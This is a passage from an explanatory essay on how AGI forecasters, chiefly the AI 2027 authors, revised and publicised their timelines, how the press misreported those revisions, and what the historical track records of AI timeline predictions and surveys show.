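| Lifland's old and new medians | Mid-2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |
| The scenario's year and Lifland's new median | Mid-2027 | January 2035 | 7.5 years |

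The newspapers' figures came from the model and not from these medians, but their comparison had the same flaw as the last row.

The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame. It said comparing modal years with medians was wrong "but tricky", because it had not reported its old medians or its new modal years very prominently. Other readers had also told it that they had trouble following the changes.

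The group defended its labelling of the default forecast. The website opened with Lifland's parameters because he was the first author, and text beside the graphs identified them as his. But the group switched the default to Kokotajlo's parameters to avoid confusion because, as Lifland told AXRP, Kokotajlo is better known. This was sensible because readers often take the first forecast a website shows as its main prediction, regardless of the label.

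The correction did not reach everyone. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034. Both figures were wrong, and the group had corrected them nine months earlier. By October, Kokotajlo had also moved his dates earlier twice, and his median for an automated coder (AC) was November 2027. The article appeared on an obscure website, so it is weak evidence of what most people believed.

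### Was the title a mistake?

Readers objected to the title *AI 2027* within days. Randaly (2025), in *Comments on "AI 2027"*, found it "very odd" because the forecasters' median forecasts for a superhuman coder were 2028, 2030 and 2033.

At about the same time, Max Harms explained in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI, why such a story tends to predict events too early. The *AI 2027* authors wrote the story by repeatedly choosing the most plausible next step. This method leaves out wars, trade disputes and other shocks because each is unlikely, even though some delay of this kind is quite likely. Similarly, someone might add up the steps of a project and get four months, but expect it to take six because something usually goes wrong.

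Harms predicted that people would look back on the scenario and think it was too fast. He wished the authors had made this prediction more visibly themselves, instead of in places like a footnote.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, later criticized the title more harshly. He wrote that it sacrificed credibility "come 2027" for short-term gains, and called it "pretending to be a prophet". He had not complained at the time because he didn't expect objecting to have any effect. Kokotajlo replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected. Yudkowsky accepted that his silence might have been a mistake.

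Kokotajlo also described an internal survey the team used in choosing the name. His first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", named after his 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Discussions had convinced him that the title should be short and include the year. With hindsight, he thought only his third choice would have been better than the chosen name, though its proposed web address also contained "2027".

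Others defended the title. One person thought no alternative would have attracted as much attention, and another pointed out that the scenario spends only about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence looks like. A third argued that if AI still seems like an ordinary technology at the end of 2027, calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have saved its reputation. That is probably right, but the argument doesn't apply to a title without a year.

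Lifland thought it was fine to build a scenario around the modal year if that year fell between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors were open about it. AI 2027 met the first condition even under his own forecast, since he gave events about a one-in-five chance of moving that fast. He was less satisfied with the authors' openness. In reply to the blogger who looked forward to Christmas 2027, he wrote that they should probably have made their uncertainty about timelines clearer, or moved the story later when Kokotajlo's median changed. He later told AXRP that the name had made people focus on timelines more than the authors anticipated.

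The blogger thought the front page already had enough disclaimers and doubted that more would have helped, because a precise, dated story with academic-looking research behind it made the authors seem confident anyway. Later newspaper coverage supports this view. Despite the front-page warnings, newspapers reported that the authors had been sure of 2027, and they attributed Lifland's forecast to Kokotajlo despite the label. Readers take more from a title or a default setting than from the text that qualifies it.

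Another reader wanted the authors to rename the scenario prominently, perhaps to "If AI was 2027", and to sum up the change briefly, for example as "nearly unchanged: 2028 not 2027". Kokotajlo shared the worry but thought renaming was a "really expensive" way to draw attention to something the authors had said from the start. He added that they might have to do it anyway. He also mentioned plans for another large scenario, "AI 2032", based on Lifland's median, so that no single year would seem to represent the whole group.

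*AI 2027* kept its title. In 2026 its authors published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI 2027 front page now links to. A reader who sees only the titles could easily conclude that the authors have moved their prediction by 13 years.

### Reasons to announce changes loudly

One reason to announce a changed forecast is that people plan around dates they have heard. Ord estimated that a book he might write had about a 20% chance of arriving too late to matter, which still left 80% of its expected value. A writer who wrongly believed that AGI was certain to arrive by the end of 2027 would think a book due then was worthless. Kokotajlo's April 2025 forecast gave AGI about a 40% chance of arriving by then, which would have left the book roughly 60% of its value.

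Keeping a change quiet can also reduce trust. The reader who suggested renaming the scenario argued that people judge forecasters by what they imagine the forecasters believe. If people hear of a change months late, the forecasters appear to have altered their prediction to fit events.

In November 2025, Marcus presented Kokotajlo's view as an official postponement, though Kokotajlo had been moving towards it since February. If the front page had carried dated notes giving his forecast as 2028 in April and the end of 2029 in August, the change Marcus reported would have looked like the latest of several small steps. Krishnan might still have been angry, but it would have been harder to claim that the authors had suddenly backed down.

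Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, disagreed with Yudkowsky's criticism. He argued that people who believe in short timelines should say so loudly, so that others treat the problem as urgent and the forecasters "can stand corrected" if they are wrong. A member of the AI Futures Project agreed. By that reasoning, the authors should announce a changed forecast about as loudly as they announced the original. The first announcement reached almost a million people, and a correction in a comment thread could reach only a small fraction of them.

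### Reasons to hold back

Forecasts also change too often for each change to be major news. Kokotajlo changed his dates seven times between February 2025 and November 2026. If he had renamed the scenario each time to match his median, "AI 2027" would have become "AI 2028" before it was published, then "AI 2029" and "AI 2030", and would then have moved back towards the original. Anyone who took Marcus's advice in November 2025 to rest more easily would have heard the opposite from the same forecasters a year later.

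The reversal does not mean that the authors should have withheld the later dates. In January 2026, December 2030 was Kokotajlo's best estimate, and nobody could have known which way he would move next. The November 2026 forecast could also reverse. Twelve days after it came out, Tadepalli argued that people were "updating too quickly". If the risk of reversal justified withholding later dates, it would also justify withholding earlier ones. That risk is a better reason to publish a range with every date, so that a later change in either direction looks ordinary.

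Renaming the scenario would also make it harder to grade. The scenario is useful partly because people can compare its dated predictions with events. If the authors changed those dates whenever they changed their minds, readers would have to find an old copy to grade the original forecast. With a dated note on the front page, the authors can give their current view without changing the prediction.

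The January 2026 articles also show that publicity can spread a distorted version of a change, but some coverage in November 2026 was more accurate. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune"), compared Kokotajlo's earlier 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 with the group's new view that one would probably arrive in 2027. It also warned readers that METR's estimate of AI's contribution was a guess.

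Lifland and colleagues probably helped make the Chinese report accurate by putting the old and new forecasts for the same milestone next to each other near the top of their post, so a journalist did not have to find the earlier figure. In December 2025, by contrast, the old medians were hard to find. The report's summary line still contained an error. It gave five months as how much earlier the SAR forecast had moved, when that was how far the group thought AI-driven acceleration was ahead of the scenario. One article cannot show that a clear comparison prevents mistakes, but including one is an easy precaution.

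Lifland gave another reason for restraint in June 2025. He was considering a prominent disclaimer that the timelines forecast depended heavily on judgement, but he worried that people outside his community would dismiss the forecast as useless. He admitted this might be motivated reasoning. The worry is a weak reason to leave out a disclaimer, because readers who overestimate how solid a forecast is will feel deceived when it changes. He could have addressed the worry by explaining why he trusted his judgement.

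### Were later and earlier dates announced with equal force?

The largest revision towards later dates came in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which the group published on New Year's Eve 2025. The post's opening mentioned that the new model gave later dates, but its title referred only to the model. The detailed comparison with the AI 2027 models came after a long explanation of the new model, more than 38 minutes into an audio version.

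In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues put their conclusion in the title of their post, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". They said they wanted to publish quickly because the topic was urgent, and they called for the industry to pause or substantially slow its most advanced AI development. Kokotajlo shared the post on X and, according to 凤凰网, wrote that he felt fear, sadness and anger. An equivalent title in December 2025 would have been something like "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Probably Won't Happen in 2027".

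Some of this difference is reasonable. Someone who learns a month late that AGI is more likely in 2030 than in 2027 has usually lost little. But a month's delay matters much more to someone who believes the November forecast, because a SAR might arrive within about 13 months. The group also changed its forecast in December 2025 mainly because it had improved its model, while in November 2026 it was responding to surprising evidence from METR.

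The AI Futures Project did not announce every move to an earlier date as prominently as it did in November. In April 2026, it gave its update a plain title, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In August, it opened its update by saying that its timelines had not changed much. The November post stands out because the forecasters thought its news was far more important.

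Still, readers who notice only titles would have learned from the authors when their AGI forecast moved earlier, but never when it moved later. They heard about the later dates from Marcus and the newspapers, in an exaggerated form, so the authors lost the chance to explain the change first.

The press also gave the later announcement plenty of attention. On 19 November, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), in the military news site Defense One, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". "May" is fair for superintelligence, since even the AI Futures Project gave top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) only a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

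### Which practices worked?

In April 2026, the group tentatively planned to update its forecasts every quarter. The next update, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, came out on 16 August and explains that work on *AI 2040*, changes to the model and a post about regulation had delayed it. Another followed 12 weeks later. A regular schedule is most useful when there is little to report, as in August, because it shows readers that the forecasters would mention a change even if it weren't dramatic. It also reduces the temptation to wait for exciting news. But if updates slip whenever the team is busy, readers again have to guess whether silence means nothing has changed.

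Public grading worked well as a form of disclosure. When newer data suggested a faster pace than Lifland and Kokotajlo had reported in February, they added the new figure directly below the old one, with the month of the change. This was probably the best placed of the group's corrections, because anyone who returned to check the original number would see it.

The January 2026 history of forecasts was also valuable. Lifland listed his own and Kokotajlo's medians, usually with the words they had used at the time, and admitted twice that he had forgotten why he changed his mind. The list lets readers compare medians with medians, which would have prevented the main error in the newspapers. The group extended it in April. It would help more on the AI 2027 front page, where most people first see the forecast, than in a blog post.

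The interactive model lets anyone change the inputs and see how the predicted dates move. The website also stores the forecasters' predictions by date, so a reader in November could still open Kokotajlo's August forecast. This makes it hard for a forecaster to forget or soften an old view. But showing only one forecast by default hides disagreement within the group. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for an automated coder (AC) were more than two years apart, so opening the website with both forecasts would represent the group's views more accurately.

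Ord recommends giving broad ranges instead of single dates. For a general audience, he suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. This summary would have accurately described both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's views in April 2025, January 2026 and November 2026, so neither would have had to correct it.

Some readers doubted that ranges would work in conversation. One had tried telling friends that AGI might well come between 2030 and 2040, but this sounded too vague to be useful. Another suggested giving the 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile, because American students already see universities' test scores reported in a similar way. Ord also divided Kokotajlo's distribution by presidential term, with a 28% chance during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later.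 Politicians may find this easier to use than percentiles, because it shows which administration is likely to face the problem.

A forecast's wording can be as unclear as its dates. After the January correction, a reader suggested giving terms such as "likely" fixed meanings, as intelligence analysts do. In their November summary, Lifland and colleagues wrote that a SAR would "likely" arrive in 2027, which could mean a probability of 55% or 85%. Their range for TED-AI is wide, but it at least shows how much they disagree or don't know.

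A range as broad as Ord's has the opposite problem to a title with a year in it, because it stayed accurate throughout these revisions without conveying any of them. Most people may not need to know more, but an official deciding what to prepare for in 2027 needs to know the current chance that AGI will arrive that year and whether that chance has risen. One commenter also argued that people should concentrate on short timelines even if their range is broad, because early arrival would be more dangerous and fewer people are preparing for it.

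Mowshowitz concluded from the November forecasts that people should be ready for AI to advance very rapidly in 2027. He also thought a plan was bad if it would fail should the crucial events take longer.

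## What do the track records of AI timeline predictions show?

People have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and all the dates that have passed were too early. Forecasts of what AI will do within a few years have been more accurate, with errors in both directions. In 2022, forecasters badly underestimated AI's future scores on several tests. Forecasts for 2025 were roughly right about most test scores but far too low on revenue, and in 2026 most forecasters again expected too little progress. *AI 2027*, however, overestimated progress in 2025. Nobody has a track record on fully automated AI research, because it hasn't happened yet.

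Three kinds of record bear on the question:

| Record | What readers can learn from it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Dates for human-level AI, often decades ahead | Whether people expected it too early | Whether anyone expected it too late, until it arrives |
| Questions that resolve within a few years | How accurate forecasters are, and which way they err | Whether the same people are right about automated research |
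| Detailed models and scenarios | Which assumptions and events the author got right so far | Whether the rest of the model or story will hold |

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers had collected for the organisation now called MIRI. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI about as capable as a person. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of those dates to a single year, taking the midpoint if someone gave a range and the stated year if someone gave a year with a 50% chance.

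This conversion is rough. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later cleaned-up version of the collection, gives the example of one person who expects AI in about 100 years and another who expects it within about 100 years. They probably mean much the same thing, but taking midpoints could put their predictions 50 years apart.

Armstrong and Sotala found that 34 of the 95 predictions they examined put AI 16 to 25 years away. The share was 34% among the people they classed as experts and 39% among the rest. Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and those had also clustered at about 16 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

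That conclusion came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. The column they had apparently used recorded how each person reached a prediction, and it marked 62 predictions as relying on "expert authority". That label could cover an expert who gave no reasons or a non-expert who cited experts. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, and Armstrong regrouped an edited version of the data by occupation:

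| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look different, but they are small. The percentages are consistent with a total of 58 predictions, only eight of them from "others", so one prediction changes that group's figures by about 12 points. AGI researchers may also have chosen their field because they already thought AGI was near. If so, their earlier dates are weak evidence of what they learned there.

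The preference for dates about 20 years away remained after the correction. One cynical explanation is that predictors choose such dates to make their work seem important without risking embarrassment during their careers. Another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, fit the data poorly. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

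A forecaster could also say "20 years" every year in good faith. If they think AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, their median is always about 20 years away, however long they have already waited. If they are right, there is a 12.5% chance that 60 years pass without AI, so a wait that long would count against their view but would not refute it.

The data are a weak test of whether the horizon moved over the decades, because most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another. However, AI Impacts found that all six predictions made before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, which was the median distance. If early predictors were no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of all six falling below the median would be 1 in 64.

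All the predictions known to have failed gave dates that were too early, but this would be true however good the predictors were, because a prediction that is too late can't be proved wrong until AI arrives. For example, a 1970 prediction of AI by 1990 failed in 1990, but a 1970 prediction of AI in 2100 could still be right. If AI reaches human level around 2030, predictions of 2100, which are among those that look safest today, will turn out to be about 70 years too late.

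### Surveys of AI researchers

People who publish predictions are also an unusual group, because someone who thinks AI is 80 years away has less reason to write about it. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the survey respondents predicted dates roughly a decade later.

The largest surveys went to everyone who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI is more demanding than top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) because it includes physical work. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from 2019, whose milestone was somewhat easier because it covered only 90%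 of economically relevant tasks.

| Survey year | Researchers | Year by which they gave a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The predicted date hardly changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. Grace and colleagues also added researchers from four more publication venues in 2023, but those researchers gave similar answers to the rest, so the larger sample doesn't explain the change.

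Researchers had not been moving steadily towards earlier dates before the large shift in 2023. Zhang and colleagues resurveyed people who had answered in 2016 and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. Between 2016 and 2019, this group's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, though the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the chance of HLMI by certain years, and the other half for the year when the chance would reach a certain level. In 2023 the 50% date was 34 years away with the first wording and 17 years away with the second. That difference is larger than the 13-year revision, though the revision also appeared among respondents who got the same wording.

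Asking about jobs instead of tasks changed the answers even more. Researchers put the full automation of labour in 2116, 48 years earlier than the 2022 prediction but still 69 years after HLMI. A machine that can do every task should be able to do nearly every job, so most respondents probably had no settled date in mind for either.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but their forecasts for the 32 tasks included in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a good history essay, moved only one year earlier on average. Someone who expects AI to do each of these tasks one year sooner has little reason to expect HLMI 13 years sooner, unless they have also changed their mind about what remains to be done after those tasks. The 2023 result is good evidence that researchers came to expect faster progress, but weak evidence that HLMI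 will arrive around 2047.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a similar date. A panel of computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and others answered it in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The survey defines AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at 90% of the non-physical work in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the human cost.

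These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Assuming it does arrive, the experts gave a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Their overall chance reaches 50% when this conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which is around 2057, halfway between the two dates. This is much later than the forecasts that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland published a few weeks earlier. The panel answered six months before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

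### Underestimates from 2022

Short-range forecasts are easier to judge. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to answer 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and other threats. By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how likely each group had thought the AI results that actually occurred:

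| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the superforecasters had given these four outcomes less than a 10% chance. But a forecaster who expected language models to improve slowly would have got them all wrong for that one reason, so the errors aren't independent.

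The experts came closer on AI, but across all the resolved questions, they and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. The same tournament included questions about green technology, where both groups expected too much progress and the experts expected more than the superforecasters. For example, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts' tendency to expect fast technical progress made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology.

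Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it did not beat extending the trend either. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, anyone who departs from a trend when forecasting AI should have a specific reason.

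### Mixed results for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey from AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so most were far more bullish than the researchers in the conference surveys. Epoch AI reviewed their median forecasts for the end of the year:

| Measure | Start | Forecast | Result | Actual rise as a share of forecast rise |
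|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
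| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

The last column is approximate, because some people answered before OpenAI's o3 model raised several of the starting scores.

The median forecast was too high on only one of the five tests, SWE-bench, which was also one of the worst results in the grading of *AI 2027*. Forecasters had reasoned that companies were training their models for this test and that scores usually climb quickly to the top once they pass halfway. They were wrong about Cybench partly because they misjudged companies' behaviour rather than AI's abilities. Many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at breaking into computers attracts scrutiny.

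The revenue forecast was the most surprising miss, since the forecasters expected AI to transform the world. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an old figure for OpenAI's revenue. The three companies' revenue actually started at about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold.

The same people greatly overestimated public concern, so being bullish about AI didn't push all of their errors in one direction. Epoch AI also found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted 2025 outcomes about as accurately as people who expected it later.

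### Too slow in 2026, with exceptions

In late 2025, a Forecasting Research Institute panel forecast AI scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed on 20 December.

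Experts' five-year forecast came true within weeks, but a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the forecast for 2026 amounts to about two. Earlier models had already solved three between them, although no single model had solved more than one. The experts were too cautious, but a gap of about three problems is weak evidence about AI's general progress.

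The panel's forecast of time horizons is more informative. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's long-run trend. If the time horizon kept doubling about every four months, as it has since 2024, it would exceed six hours by then. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

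In October 2026, Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, as had Todd himself, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030. The leaders of AI companies were mostly the only ones who had been too optimistic, and "only a little".

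That last judgement is generous. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders predicted for six months ahead took six to 18 months. This is a pace multiplier of 0.33 to 1 in the terms used to grade *AI 2027*. At the same pace, something predicted for two years ahead would take two to six years, which is a large difference for a company or government making plans.

*AI 2027* is another exception, since events in 2025 moved more slowly than its scenario. In August 2026 its forecasters underestimated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, if METR is right about the speedup. They returned their dates to 2027 because of this error, which concerns a quantity much closer to automated research than any test score.

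### The Riemann hypothesis

Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress that comes from steady work, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight. Their example of the second kind was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They doubted that anyone could estimate when a proof would come, and took the problem's age as a hint that one wasn't close.

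In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier".

Other forecasts of AI in mathematics were similar, though a single date overstates their confidence. The median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, in December 2035. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had attracted only 17 forecasters, who gave a 26.5% chance of success before 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters each gave about a 20% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help solve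 one, by 2030.

The proof may not count as a success on either question for years, if at all. Metaculus requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof, but Alpöge worked with Claude. The panel's question depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after publication before awarding the prizes.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explained that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of this waiting period. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no", and Mayland will deserve a good score for reading the rules carefully. But someone who gave 2% because they thought AI was nowhere near such a proof will get the same score, so scores alone would not show which of the two understood AI's progress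 better.

### Cotra's model and its assumptions

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, often called "Biological Anchors", derives its median of about 2050 from explicit assumptions, so readers can check those as well as the date. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed this and other methods for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models wrote most of the first draft, and people directed, checked and revised it. The review concludes that progress has outrun Cotra's assumptions, because algorithms became more efficient faster than she expected and developers also used more computing power. Putting newer data into models like hers gives a central estimate of around 2030.

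A small error in a growth rate can have this effect because it compounds. Suppose a model implies that human-level AI needs 10 million times as much effective compute as developers have now. They would get there in just under 15 years if effective compute tripled every year, but in nine if it grew sixfold.

Researchers can compare the growth in effective compute that a forecast assumes with real growth every year, but they can't yet check how much effective compute human-level AI needs. Cotra estimated that amount by comparison with the human brain, and her estimate could be wrong by a factor of thousands in either direction. A thousandfold error would move the date by almost four years if effective compute grows sixfold a year, or by more than six years if it grows threefold. So the evidence since 2020 shows that the growth she assumed was too slow, but it doesn't show that 2030 is right.

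Cotra's short-range record is also good but imperfect. She came third of 421 participants in the AI Digest survey for 2025, but her forecast of time horizons for 2026 soon proved far too low.

### Grading "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, written more than a year before ChatGPT came out, is the main reason many people took *AI 2027* seriously. In *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026), Cleo Nardo judges that the scenario's technical predictions held up but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not.

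Nardo counts several of Kokotajlo's predictions as correct. Kokotajlo predicted that programs trained to continue a text would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then agents that work in teams. He also predicted that AI revenue in 2023 would cover training runs costing more than $100 million, and that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations.

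Some of the correct predictions are easier to grade than others. A grader can look up the size of a training run, but Nardo also credits Kokotajlo with calling 2026 the age of the AI assistant, and a sympathetic grader could have found support for that in 2024 or 2025 as well. Kokotajlo's predicted order of events is more impressive, since few people in 2021 expected models to reason by writing notes to themselves.

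Scott Alexander's review had already noted two of the misses, on chip export limits and AI propaganda. *AI 2027* has so far shown a similar weakness in its scenario of China nationalising AI research. Nardo's explanation is that extending a straight line on a graph works well for computing power and test scores, but there are few such trends to extend for political change. This weakness also matters for forecasts of automated AI research, because a government could slow that research down.

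The 2021 scenario is better evidence for the method of following trends closely and taking them seriously than for Kokotajlo's personal foresight. He has recalled that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI thought the scenario seemed about right at the time, so others who used this method could apparently also see several years ahead. But the scenario ends in 2026, before AI takes over research. Kokotajlo considers *AI 2027* more speculative because it goes on to describe an intelligence explosion.

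### Why nobody has a record on automated research

Armstrong and Sotala drew on research showing that experts make good judgements when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters get this feedback every day, but people predicting fully automated AI research have never had any. The definition of the event may also change before it happens, as the definition of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) already has.

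Forecasters can get some feedback by breaking the problem into smaller predictions, but skill at those may not carry over to the larger question. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their views on long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of forecasters did not lean towards optimism or pessimism. This result concerns the risk of catastrophe, not the date of AGI, but Epoch AI's finding about people with long and short timelines is consistent with it.

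One reason is that people can agree on what AI will score on tests next year and still disagree on how close those scores show AGI to be. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil. Erdil long expected AGI to take decades, largely because he thought test scores were a poor guide to how close it was. If both men forecast next year's scores perfectly, readers would learn nothing about which of them is right about the value of test scores as a guide.

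Forecasters' reputations can also mislead, because people usually notice forecasters after they have been right. Suppose 100 people each publish five predictions, each with an even chance of coming true. On average, about three of them will get all five right by luck. Someone who looks for good forecasters afterwards will find those three and may never hear of the other 97. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario contained many more than five predictions, some of them quite specific, so luck is unlikely to explain all of his success. But nobody has graded all the scenarios that people wrote that year, so it is hard to say how unusual his success was.

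RAND's review also notes that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and treats their agreement as a stronger signal than any one of them. On Metaculus, for example, the median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The agreement shows that the change isn't a quirk of one method, but it is less useful as a check on accuracy, because the forecasters were all watching the same AI systems improve and reading many of the same arguments.

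Even the arrival of fully automated AI research would leave forecasters' calibration largely untested, because it is a single event. A well-calibrated forecaster's 40% predictions come true about 40% of the time. It takes about two dozen independent questions to distinguish that forecaster from one whose 40% predictions come true only 20% of the time.
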